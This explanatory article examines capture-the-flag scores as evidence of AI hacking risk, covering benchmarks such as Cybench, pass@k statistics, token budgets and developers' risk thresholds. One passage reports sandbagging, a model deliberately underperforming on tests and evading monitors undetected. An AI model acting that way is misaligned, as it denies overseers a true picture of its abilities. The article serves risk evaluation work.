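# Capture-the-flag scores as a measure of AI hacking risk

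## What capture-the-flag challenges are and why AI developers use them

A capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, is a hacking puzzle. Its designer builds a program, file or server with a deliberate weakness and hides a secret string, the flag, where only someone who exploits the weakness should be able to read it. A player solves the challenge by submitting the flag. The games began in the mid-1990s at DEF CON, a hacker conference in the United States. People first valued them as a legal way to practise attack and defence, according to *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026), and universities and companies later adopted them to teach, train staff and test skills.

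Most contests follow one of two formats. In a jeopardy contest, teams solve separate challenges for points. In an attack-defence contest, each team protects its own servers while attacking everyone else's. AI tests mostly use challenges from jeopardy contests, because each one is easy to rerun on its own.

Researchers have been giving language models capture-the-flag challenges since 2023, partly to judge how dangerous a model could be in a cyberattack. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) lists OpenAI and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) among the organisations that assess the risk this way. Both sort their challenges into high-school, university and professional levels.

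### A challenge from start to finish

Here is an invented challenge of the easiest kind, worth 50 points. The player reads in the description that a town library has put its loan receipts online and that the head librarian keeps a secret in hers. The player also gets the address of a small website, a guest login and the format of the flag, which is the word "flag" followed by some text in curly brackets.

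The player logs in, borrows a book and opens her receipt. The web address ends in 1042. Other receipts are probably numbered too, so she changes 1042 to 1041 and sees a stranger's receipt. The site checks that a visitor has logged in but not whose receipt she is asking for. This is the vulnerability, the flaw an attacker can use. The head librarian presumably had the first account, so the player tries 1. A receipt for an atlas appears, with flag{check_who_is_asking} in the notes. The edited address is her exploit, the input that uses the flaw to gain access. She pastes the flag into the contest's scoring page, which compares it with the stored answer and adds 50 points.

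The scoring page would have added the same 50 points if a friend had sent her the string.

Harder challenges need several such steps. One from a Hong Kong contest, which Zhang and colleagues use as their worked example, gives the player a copy of a website's code. One file contains a username and password, and another contains a faulty comparison that lets a visitor skip the one-time passcode. The copy has only a dummy flag, so the player must carry out the attack on the live server to get the real one.

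Organisers sort challenges into categories. The examples below come from CSAW, New York University's annual student contest, as described in *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska et al., 2024).

| Category | What the solver does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Web | Attacks a website or the service behind it, for instance by slipping commands into a form | A small website with a hint about "smuggling" (50 points) |
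| Cryptography | Recovers a secret from weak or misused encryption | Work out an administrator's code, the sum of three other users' codes, from encrypted versions alone (500 points) |
| Binary exploitation ("pwn") | Makes a running program misbehave, for instance by feeding it more data than it has room for | Overflow a program's buffer (75 points) |
| Reverse engineering | Works out what a compiled program does without its source code | Get the flag out of a program that will not print it (75 points) |
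| Forensics | Searches disk images, logs or damaged files for traces | Turn a file of seemingly random numbers back into a QR code (50 points) |

A sixth category, miscellaneous, covers everything else, such as phone apps and scripting tasks. Organisers set the points for each challenge by guessing its difficulty. Some later AI tests instead measure difficulty by first-solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took in the original contest.

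### Write-ups

Contests typically run for 24 to 48 hours, as Gupta, Gabani and colleagues (2025) note in *CTF Archive*, and the organisers usually shut the servers down afterwards. The write-ups stay public. These are accounts of how somebody solved a challenge, and they often include the flag.

Competitors write up their solutions to teach each other. FAU's *Writeups*, a page from a university security club, asks members for a rough, honest account that includes the dead ends, because those are what other people learn from. *CTF Events* (2021), a report from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, says that releasing challenges and solutions afterward helps the wider community.

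Individuals can upload write-ups to CTFtime, a database of contests, though Gupta and colleagues find these often scant. Many organisers put their challenge files on GitHub, sometimes with solutions. The ImaginaryCTF team publishes challenge files, flags and write-ups together. Gupta and colleagues also host more than 650 old challenges in playable form on pwn.college, a teaching site at Arizona State University. The site's *CTF Archive* includes CSAW challenges going back to 2011.

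All this helps students, but it makes old challenges harder to reuse as exams for AI. Language models train on text from the public web, and an agent with internet access can search for the answer while it works.

### Agents, scaffolds and run records

A language model by itself only produces text. To attempt a challenge, it needs a scaffold, which is a program that runs the model's text as commands on a computer and passes the results back. The scaffold also includes the model's tools, instructions and limits. A model working in this loop is called an agent.

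Zhang and colleagues describe each step of the loop as three operations. At step *t*, the model reads its memory *m*ₜ and produces a response *r*ₜ, which contains an action *a*ₜ such as a command. The computer executes the action, which changes its state from *s*ₜ₋₁ to *s*ₜ and yields an output *o*ₜ. The scaffold then combines the old memory with *r*ₜ and *o*ₜ to make the new memory *m*ₜ₊₁. The loop stops when the agent submits an answer or runs out of steps. In their own agent, the memory held only the opening instructions and the last three exchanges, so the model lost anything older unless it had repeated it in a more recent response.

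The choice of scaffold can greatly affect whether a model solves a challenge. In one challenge, the flag was split into two pieces hidden in different parts of a script. With a scaffold that required a written reflection at every step, GPT-4o decoded one piece, noted that it looked like a fragment, kept searching and solved the challenge. With a scaffold that required only the next command, the same model failed all three attempts. It submitted half a flag twice and a string it had not decoded once.

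A CTF score depends on the scaffold as well as the model. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o on 85 high-school-level challenges. In a basic scaffold, it solved 26 with one attempt at each. They then gave the agent its full history, more turns and the software it kept trying to use, asked it to write down a thought before acting, and had a second model, o1-preview, draw up a plan. With five attempts per challenge, this agent solved 81. Some of the gain came from the extra attempts, since the basic scaffold solved 43 when given ten. But most of it came from the changes to the scaffold and the added planner, with GPT-4o still choosing every command.

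Each attempt also leaves a run record, the full log of the agent's messages, commands and their results. A typical one appears in *Language Agents as Hackers*, a 2023 workshop paper by Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues. The task was to find a named file on a compressed copy of a disk. The agent unpacked the copy, made sure it had a toolkit for reading disks, listed the disk's partitions, searched one of them for the file name, printed the file and submitted the flag in it. A reader can tell from the log where the flag came from, but not from the score. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) lists several other ways to get the same flag: reading it where the challenge left it exposed, recalling a public solution, retrieving a write-up, or guessing.

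### From contest puzzle to AI test

The workshop paper introduced InterCode-CTF, the first widely used set of CTFs for language agents. Yang and colleagues took 100 challenges from picoCTF, a contest that Carnegie Mellon University runs for high-school students. They solved each one on the picoCTF site, copied its files into an isolated environment and solved it again there to check that it still worked. GPT-4, with ten turns per challenge, solved 40, including 20 of the 33 general-skills tasks but none of the four in binary exploitation. When its first attempt failed, it tended to repeat the same commands with small changes.

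In 2024 Shao and colleagues moved to university-level challenges with NYU CTF Bench. They checked and repackaged 200 CSAW challenges, dating from 2017 to 2023, from a pool of 568. They gave five models up to five attempts at each. GPT-4 did best overall but solved fewer than a tenth of the challenges in each category. Cybench, also from 2024, used 40 challenges from professional-level contests, and the best model at the time solved 17.5% of them.

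CTFs appealed to these researchers for practical reasons. Marking is automatic, because a program only has to compare two strings. Unlike a correct answer in a multiple-choice exam, a matching flag shows that the agent carried out a task rather than recognised a description of it, provided it did not get the flag some other way. The marking can also be lenient. InterCode-CTF is still used to test small models that run on local hardware, and *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) lets an agent that submits a wrong flag try another.

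Developers also liked these challenges because they are safe. The target is a dummy, so a successful attack harms nobody. The agent works inside a container, a sealed-off environment that the tester can delete afterwards. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the underlying software, calls this isolation crucial because some of the commands an agent needs could permanently damage a real machine.

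Contests also provide human results for comparison. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) reports that an agent solved 19 of the 46 challenges in picoCTF 2024, a score in the top 23.6% of participating teams. Few other tests of dangerous abilities can rank a model among thousands of people who took the same test. The comparison is less precise than it looks, though, because many entrants are beginners who solve a challenge or two and leave.

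The challenges also took little work to turn into an AI test. Gupta and colleagues report that organisers spend hundreds of hours over several months writing a contest. Two of the InterCode-CTF researchers converted all 100 of their challenges in six hours. They saved this time by reusing published material, so the solutions were already online before the test existed.

### Three explanations for rising scores

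Scores have climbed quickly. On InterCode-CTF, the number of challenges solved rose from 40 out of 100 in 2023 to 81 out of 85 by the end of 2024, and the strongest models now solve nearly all of Cybench. The three main explanations for this rise predict different results when a tester tries the same models on published challenges, then new ones, then real targets.

| If the gains come from… | Published challenges | New challenges | Real software and networks |
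|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised or looked-up answers | Scores rise | No gain | No gain |
| Skill confined to puzzles | Scores rise | Scores rise | No gain |
| General exploitation ability | Scores rise | Scores rise | Attacks succeed more often |

Researchers have suspected since the early tests that models memorise answers. Turtayev and colleagues noticed that an agent running on an older model sometimes submitted flags from other challenges when it was stuck. They thought partial contamination was likely but could not confirm it or rule it out, and still believed most of the improvement was real.

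One argument that CTF scores measure puzzle-solving rather than real hacking ability is that players know in advance that a flaw exists, that they can reach it, and that a flag will confirm their success. An attacker facing a company's servers has no such assurance. Zhang and colleagues concede that some challenges are toy problems and that each one usually demonstrates a single skill, whereas real attacks may chain many flaws together. They still hold that carefully chosen CTFs can stand in for real hacking, and anyone who treats a score as a warning has to assume roughly the same.

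More than one explanation can be true at once. A model might remember a third of the answers and work out the rest, so the size of each drop matters more than whether there is one. A drop can also mislead if the new challenges are harder than the old ones. When Shao and colleagues compared models with human teams, Claude 3 scored 1,500 points in the 2022 CSAW final, above the human median of 1,321, but zero in 2023. Zhang and colleagues point out that the 2023 contest came after the model's training data ended, which is consistent with memorisation. But single challenges were worth up to 500 points, so Claude 3 may have solved only three in 2022, and GPT-4's score rose from zero in 2022 to 300 in the 2023 qualifying round.

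## How an AI's attempts become a benchmark score

Cybench is a good example of how individual attempts become a published percentage. Zhang and colleagues took its 40 tasks from four contests: 17 from HackTheBox, 12 from SekaiCTF, 9 from GlacierCTF and 2 from HKCert. They chose contests whose challenges still ran and came with good solutions. For each task, they wrote a script that solves it and prints the flag, so that a broken task would not count as a model's failure.

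Sixteen tasks are cryptography and only two are binary exploitation, so cryptography counts eight times as much in the final percentage.

Most of the tasks were too hard for the models of 2024, so nearly all pass-or-fail scores would have been zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore added subtasks, which are questions that lead step by step to the flag. In the Hong Kong challenge with the one-time passcode, the agent has to name the file that leaks the password, the file with the faulty check, the faulty operator and the type of value that gets past the check, and then give the flag. GPT-4o got every question right except the second.

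An agent's attempts can produce three scores. In an unguided run, the agent sees only the task and scores 1 if it finds the flag or 0 if it doesn't. In a guided run, it gets the questions one at a time and receives two scores. The guided score counts only the flag, so GPT-4o's run earns 1. The subtask score is the share of questions answered correctly, so the same run earns 0.8.

| Model (one attempt per task) | Unguided | Guided, flag only | Guided, share of subtasks |
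|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |

Each column has a different leader. Each task is worth 2.5 points, so Claude's unguided lead over GPT-4o is two tasks. The last column partly measures how often a model answers. GPT-4o and o1-preview each got nearly 60% of their submitted answers right, but GPT-4o answered only 49% of the subtasks, while o1-preview answered 78%. Guidance can also give agents more steps. They had 15 steps for an unguided task and five for each subtask of a guided one, so they had 25 for the guided passcode challenge.

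### First-solve time

Zhang and colleagues rank the tasks by first-solve time, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024, first-solve time predicted the models' results well. Without guidance, no model solved a task with a first-solve time above 11 minutes, while 73% of the tasks at or below 11 minutes were solved by at least one model.

The time a team takes to solve a challenge in a competition can be a poor guide to how long it would take one person. The clock starts when the challenge opens, and the recorded time doesn't show how many people worked on it or when they began. *Introducing SOLVE*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous hacking skills, describes several reasons the recorded time may be longer than the work itself. A team may put off a challenge that carries few points, its members may be asleep in another time zone, and some solutions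 need a long computation after the team has worked out the method.

Other factors shorten the first-solve time. It comes from the fastest of several hundred or several thousand teams, and the winners may have split the work. In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), Sean Peters tried to measure how long a hacking task AI models can handle, in human working time. Peters used Cybench's first-solve times as the main anchor and got much lower figures than METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had found for software engineering. Peters accepts that timing the fastest group instead of a typical expert may explain a good part of the gap.

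The time allowed makes little difference to a beginner. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an experiment in which novices and technically skilled people found the harder CTFs very difficult, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. RAND adds that users without cyber expertise can now solve all of those challenges with AI agents.

Some of Cybench's times are also estimates. Zhang and colleagues found no first-solve times for HackTheBox, so they used the earliest solve among the eight teams that had solved every challenge. Another team may have been faster, so these 17 times are upper limits. For SekaiCTF and GlacierCTF, they had automatic announcements of each first solve.

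The passcode challenge has the least reliable solve time. An announcement 4 hours and 52 minutes into the contest named four teams that had solved it. The organisers had released a second wave of challenges at the four-hour mark and rated this one easy, so Zhang and colleagues assumed it was in that wave and recorded 52 minutes. If it had been available from the start, the time would be nearly five hours. This challenge was GPT-4o's hardest guided solve in the 2024 results.

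### SOLVE scores

Irregular designed SOLVE to rate a challenge's difficulty without holding a contest. A judge who knows the intended solution answers a fixed set of questions about four things: how hard the code is to read, how hard the flaw is to find, how hard the exploit is to write, and how much specialist knowledge the challenge requires. Each gets a mark from 0 to 10. A formula combines the marks into a score close to the highest one, so a challenge with simple code and an obvious flaw still scores near 8 if writing the exploit is marked 8.

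Scores below 4 count as easy, 4 to 6.9 as medium, 7 to 8.9 as hard, and 9 or more as expert. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's tests before release, gives very rough times for the first three bands. Easy means under an hour and a half, medium up to four hours, and hard more than four. Anthropic specifies that these are times for one person, not the first-solve time of a team with contest experience. A challenge that took the fastest team 11 minutes could therefore take one person an hour.

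Irregular checked SOLVE against 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian contest with 2,073 registered teams. SOLVE scores explained about 72% of the variation in first-solve time and 83% of the variation in how many teams solved a challenge, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. Each of those two contest statistics explains only 88% of the variation in the other, so SOLVE did fairly well. But 16 challenges is a small sample, and a few of them were far from the fitted line.

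The method also depends on judgement, and two experts can score the same challenge differently. The judge must already know the flaw, so nobody can use SOLVE to score the task of finding an unknown one. The first public version also leaves out simulated attacks on networks, which Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* is meant to cover. Irregular is unsure whether one number can describe difficulty for both people and AI models.

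### One attempt or thirty

A tester who runs a model several times on each task can report two quite different numbers. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, averaged the same way.

To estimate pass@k for one task, the tester makes *n* attempts, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and counts the successes, *c*. The formula is:

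pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts out of *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts that all failed. The fraction is the chance that a random set of *k* attempts contains no success. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and succeeds twice. There are 120 ways to pick three attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. With *k* = 1, the formula reduces to *c*/*n*, the plain success rate. With *k* = *n*, a single success brings the task's score to 100%.

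If the true success rate *p* is known and the attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For example, if a model solves a task in 20% of its attempts, the chance of 30 failures in a row is 0.8^30, or about 0.0012, so pass@30 is 99.9%.

| Success rate of a single attempt | pass@10 | pass@30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

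This calculation works for one task at a time but goes wrong if applied to an average across tasks. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half has a pass@1 and a pass@30 of 50%. A model that solves every task in half its attempts also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@30 is almost 100%.

Pass@1 fits an attacker who gets only one try, such as a novice who cannot tell a failing run from a promising one, or an intruder whose first mistake will alert the defenders. Pass@30 fits an attacker who can fail 29 times without much consequence and will recognise the success, such as an expert who practises on a private copy of the target's software. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for its network challenges, where a high pass@k may not help novices who need the model to do everything but could help experts. It also says that failed attempts matter less in web attacks,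 because attackers can test them locally, and notes that real systems resist repeated break-in attempts.

Anthropic's February card reports pass@1 for Cybench but pass@30 for the wider set of CTFs. With 30 tries at each challenge in the wider set, Opus 4.6 solved 16 of 18 in cryptography and 5 of 7 in binary exploitation, so it failed every try at the four it missed. These results aren't directly comparable with its Cybench score of 0.93, which measures success on a single try.

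The price of a success may matter more than either number to an attacker with a budget. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each attempt costs $10 and 20% of attempts succeed, a success costs $50 on average.

### Tools, steps and token budgets

In a second round of tests, Zhang and colleagues gave two models three attempts per task and counted the best one. GPT-4o's score rose from 12.5% to 17.5%, matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which did not change.

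Another setup used a terminal that stays open between commands, so the agent could type into a program while it ran. Claude's unguided score rose to 20% and its guided score rose from 17.5% to 27.5%. GPT-4o's unguided score fell to 10%, partly because it often left out the newline character that acts as the Enter key. This weakness has little to do with finding flaws in software, but in one run GPT-4o went through eight more rounds of commands before adding the newline.

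Limits on the length of an attempt matter more for recent models. Each 2024 agent had 15 steps. At each step, most could read 6,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) and write 2,000, so their attempts could use at most about 120,000 tokens each.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how much a tight limit on tokens or turns can understate a model's ability. AISI and Irregular each tested models released in November 2025 and earlier models on a subset of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. No model can fit that much text in its context window, so AISI added a tool that condenses the earlier history, and Irregular did something similar.

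Older and newer models both did better with larger token budgets, but the newer ones gained more. They benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In AISI's results, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, or a little over five points per doubling.

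The extra tokens were cheap. An AISI attempt at the full limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's attempts ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. Testing costs add up because a tester needs many tasks and several attempts at each. A serious attacker interested in one target avoids that expense, so a low token limit that saves the tester money can make the model look safer than it is.

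Irregular and AISI found that cost per success first falls as the token budget grows and then rises, since the later tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. They caution that their samples were too small to give precise success rates. They also could not fully separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, though comparing older and newer models in the same type of scaffold suggests that much of the effect comes from the model. In later tests on simulated networks, AISI found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

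The token budget can also change estimates of how long a task an AI can complete, measured by the time human experts need. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, which tested models with 2 million tokens per task. GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take human experts about 3.1 hours. When Lyptus reran the model's failures with 10 million tokens, that figure rose to 10.5 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. Some of this rise may come from the second attempt rather than the larger budget.

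### One model, three scores

A model's score can change even when the developer and benchmark stay the same. Anthropic has published three pass@1 scores on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.5. The first came with the model's release in November 2025 and covered 39 of the 40 tasks. The second, in the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, covered 37. The third, in the April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, covered 35. Anthropic attributes the missing tasks to infrastructure and, in the first two cards, also to a lack of time.

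| Anthropic's report | Tasks run | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 39 | 0.60 | 0.82 | – | – |
| February 2026 | 37 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.93 | – |
| April 2026 | 35 | – | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The April scores for the two Opus models come from a chart. Its values appear in *Section 3*, a web summary of that part of the card. Anthropic warns beside the chart that the numbers may differ from earlier ones because it had found grading errors that counted some successful submissions as failures.

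The smaller set of tasks cannot explain the whole rise in Opus 4.6's score. The model scored 0.93 on the 37 tasks in February. Even if the April set was those same tasks minus two that the model had always failed, its average on the remaining 35 would have been only 0.98. Opus 4.6 in fact solved every task at least once in 30 trials, so the average would have been lower still. The corrected marking or a fresh set of runs must therefore account for some of the rise.

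A model that solved every challenge on every attempt would also get the February result if the marker rejected 7% of correct flags at random. It would score 93% on pass@1 but still get 100% on pass@30, because one accepted flag out of 30 is enough. This kind of error therefore lowers pass@1 more than pass@30.

The earlier fall for Opus 4.5, from 0.82 to 0.79, is harder to explain. Even if it had always solved the two tasks that disappeared between November and February, its average on the remaining 37 would only have fallen to 0.81. Something else must have changed too, perhaps only random variation in new runs. The February card also describes a set of 22 cryptography challenges but gives the result out of 18, without explaining the difference.

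The safest comparisons are within a single report. The 2024 unguided scores are comparable because all eight models had one attempt at the same 40 tasks in the same scaffold, although a gap of one or two tasks means little. The April scores are also comparable because they share the 35 tasks and the corrected marking. Mythos Preview had 10 trials per task and the other models had 30, which makes its pass@1 score less precise but doesn't bias it. The February scores probably rank the models correctly, but the gaps between them are doubtful, because a marker that rejects correct flags can lower the score of a model more if it submits more of them.

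Subtracting scores from different reports can misstate the gain between models. Opus 4.5 scored 0.82 in the November report and Opus 4.6 scored 1.00 in the April report, a difference of 18 points, but the April chart shows a difference of only 11 points between the two models.

Very large differences in scores remain even when omitted tasks are counted as failures. If Mythos Preview had failed all five tasks that Anthropic left out, it would still have solved 35 of 40, or 87.5%, against 17.5% for the best model of 2024. Better models, better tools, longer runs and perhaps some looked-up flags could all have contributed to that rise, but the two percentages alone don't show how much each contributed.

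## How a score is read as a sign of risk

A developer who treats a CTF score as a warning starts with a threat model, an account of who might attack whom, by what means and with what damage. The developer then works out which skills the attack needs, picks challenges that need the same skills, and runs the AI model on them to get a score. People use the score to judge whether the model might have the dangerous ability. If they think it might, they add safeguards or hold the model back.

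For the first step, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write detailed attack scenarios and look for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers struggle most and AI help would matter most.

In its system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI explains how it connects test scores to risk. It studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits that work on real targets, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI uses professional-level CTFs to test whether a model can find and exploit flaws. It tests whole attacks on a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines, and consistency on CVE-Bench, a public set of known flaws in real web applications.

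Each step in this reasoning can go wrong. Past incidents may be a poor guide to attacks with AI, because someone who can cheaply run a thousand agents may not need each one to be reliable. The challenges may also be a poor test of the skill they are meant to measure. OpenAI tries to prevent this by using only professional CTFs that take at least two exploitation steps and can't be solved by copying a textbook example. It still warns that CTFs test isolated skills along a set path. They leave out phishing, hiding from defenders and adapting when the defenders respond.

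### Why a failure is stronger evidence than a pass

An agent that cannot exploit a small, undefended program is unlikely to break into a well-protected server, but exploiting the program does not guarantee success on the server. An easy CTF therefore works best as a rule-out test, because a model's failure is evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability.

Some invented numbers show the size of the difference. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time, and a harmless one would pass 60% of the time. If the model fails, Bayes' rule puts the chance that it is dangerous at:

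(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 3%

If it passes, the chance is:

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 28%

A failure cuts the tester's estimate that a model is dangerous from 20% to 3%, while a pass raises it only to 28%. As models improve, harmless ones also pass more often. Once they pass 95% of the time, as dangerous ones do, a pass leaves the estimate at 20%.

A failure is this reassuring only if the tester tried hard to get the model to succeed. If a poor scaffold or a small token budget makes dangerous models fail 30% of the time instead of 5%, a failure lowers the estimate only to about 16%. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, therefore calls for the best available scaffolds, the most capable settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what attackers might achieve.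 Giving the model many attempts also helps, since 30 failures are better evidence of inability than one.

A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on tests without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. Under the framework, testers must find a way around sandbagging or use a cautiously high estimate of the model's true ability.

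### Anthropic's two threat models

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes two threats. The first is that AI lets unskilled criminals attack poorly protected targets, or lets elite hackers run many more attacks at once. The main barrier to this is automation. The second is that AI carries out very advanced operations on its own, which could let a state with few resources attack as effectively as one of the world's best hacking groups and cause a catastrophe. This would probably require expert or superhuman skill, such as discovering highly novel vulnerabilities.

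Anthropic uses different kinds of challenge to assess different threats. Network challenges are its key indicators of catastrophic risk because they come closest to real operations. In them, the agent has to explore a network and break into several machines. Web, cryptography and binary-exploitation challenges mainly indicate the risk of lesser harms such as ransomware, though they might also reveal elite ability in one narrow area.

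Anthropic uses binary exploitation challenges as a rule-out test because serious attackers must be able to take control of a running program. It reasons that a model without this skill is unlikely to run an operation alone or to help an expert much. It adds that consistent success on these challenges is probably a minimum requirement for meaningful help, since real software is more complex and changes quickly.

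Opus 4.6 solved 5 of the 7 binary-exploitation challenges, so the test could not rule much out. It also did not show that the model could solve these challenges consistently, since the model had 30 attempts at each and may have solved some of the five only once.

The network result is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's chart shows that Opus 4.6 solved all five network challenges, but the text describes only four, one easy and three medium. A model that failed them almost certainly couldn't attack like a top state group, but solving them all is weak evidence that it could, because none is described as hard.

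Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, set no threshold for cyber ability at any level, so no CTF score could have triggered safeguards automatically. Anthropic instead weighed the scores alongside its own experiments and reports of real misuse, including a state-sponsored spying campaign partly automated with Claude. It judged Opus 4.6 more useful than earlier models to both attackers and defenders. It released the model with better detection of misuse and said it might block malicious traffic in real time.

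A numerical threshold would still have required judgement. Anthropic had one for AI research, where a score below 0.6 on a set of tasks would rule out the ability to replace a junior researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.61, and Anthropic then relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully do the job.

### Anthropic moves to real software

By April 2026, Anthropic had shifted its attention from CTFs to real software. Claude Mythos Preview had solved nearly all of its CTF-style tests, and Anthropic was considering whether to keep reporting such results. The main evidence in the new card was that the model could find and exploit zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maintainers, in major operating systems and browsers.

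Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public and gave access only to selected partners for defensive work. It says its scaling policy did not require this restriction.

Mythos Preview got a perfect score on Cybench, but so did Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had already put on general release. Cybench therefore could not have guided the decision about releasing Mythos Preview.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

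Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has formal levels for cyber ability. They concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Have strong safeguards before release and suitable security during development |
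| Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal | Have safeguards during development too, and halt further development until it has specified adequate standards |

A model reaches High or Critical by meeting either of the two conditions for that level.

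OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests. A model that crosses one may have reached the corresponding level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the scores and can either decide whether the model has reached the level or ask for deeper research, such as tests by outside experts. The group then reviews the safeguards. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

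OpenAI said that doing very well on CTFs, CVE-Bench and the cyber range was "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. GPT-5.2-Codex had the best CTF score of any OpenAI model, but the company judged it too inconsistent for that rating. OpenAI reached a different conclusion about the next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional CTFs | OpenAI's best score so far | Same score |
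| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber range (15 scenarios) | 53% | 80% |
| OpenAI's judgement | Below High | High cannot be ruled out |

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to cross all three thresholds. It had the same CTF score as GPT-5.2-Codex, so unless OpenAI moved the CTF threshold, GPT-5.2-Codex had already crossed it and the CTF score did not contribute to the change of verdict.

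GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex differed by only three percentage points on CVE-Bench. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three of 102 runs and could easily be chance. Yet GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen below the threshold and GPT-5.3-Codex was above it.

The cyber range gives stronger evidence, since GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex solved 8. However, scores on the range depend heavily on which scenarios are included. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 73% on the original 11 scenarios, but its score fell to 53% when OpenAI added four more, because it failed all four. The older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored higher than GPT-5.2-Codex on both sets.

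OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). The system card makes the weaker claim that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached High. On that basis, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored its use, sent some risky traffic to a less capable model and set up a programme to give trusted defenders fuller access.

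### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI used the same reasoning in August 2026 for Astra, a model still in development. After a few days of tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The company isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security rules.

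On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. In the meantime, OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI now believed its safeguards were good enough for release, with tighter limits on access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

OpenAI no longer used CTF scores in its judgement, having retired its CTF set and CVE-Bench because the best models had become too good at them. It relied instead on newer tests of exploit-writing and on attacks that its experts supervised without giving Astra any ideas. In these attacks, Astra found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working exploits from them.

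The Critical definition still left room for disagreement because it refers to "many" hardened systems. Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, saw it exploit zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI chose the stricter reading of this mixed evidence. If that was a mistake, it was a safer one than wrongly choosing the looser reading.

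### Google DeepMind's early warnings

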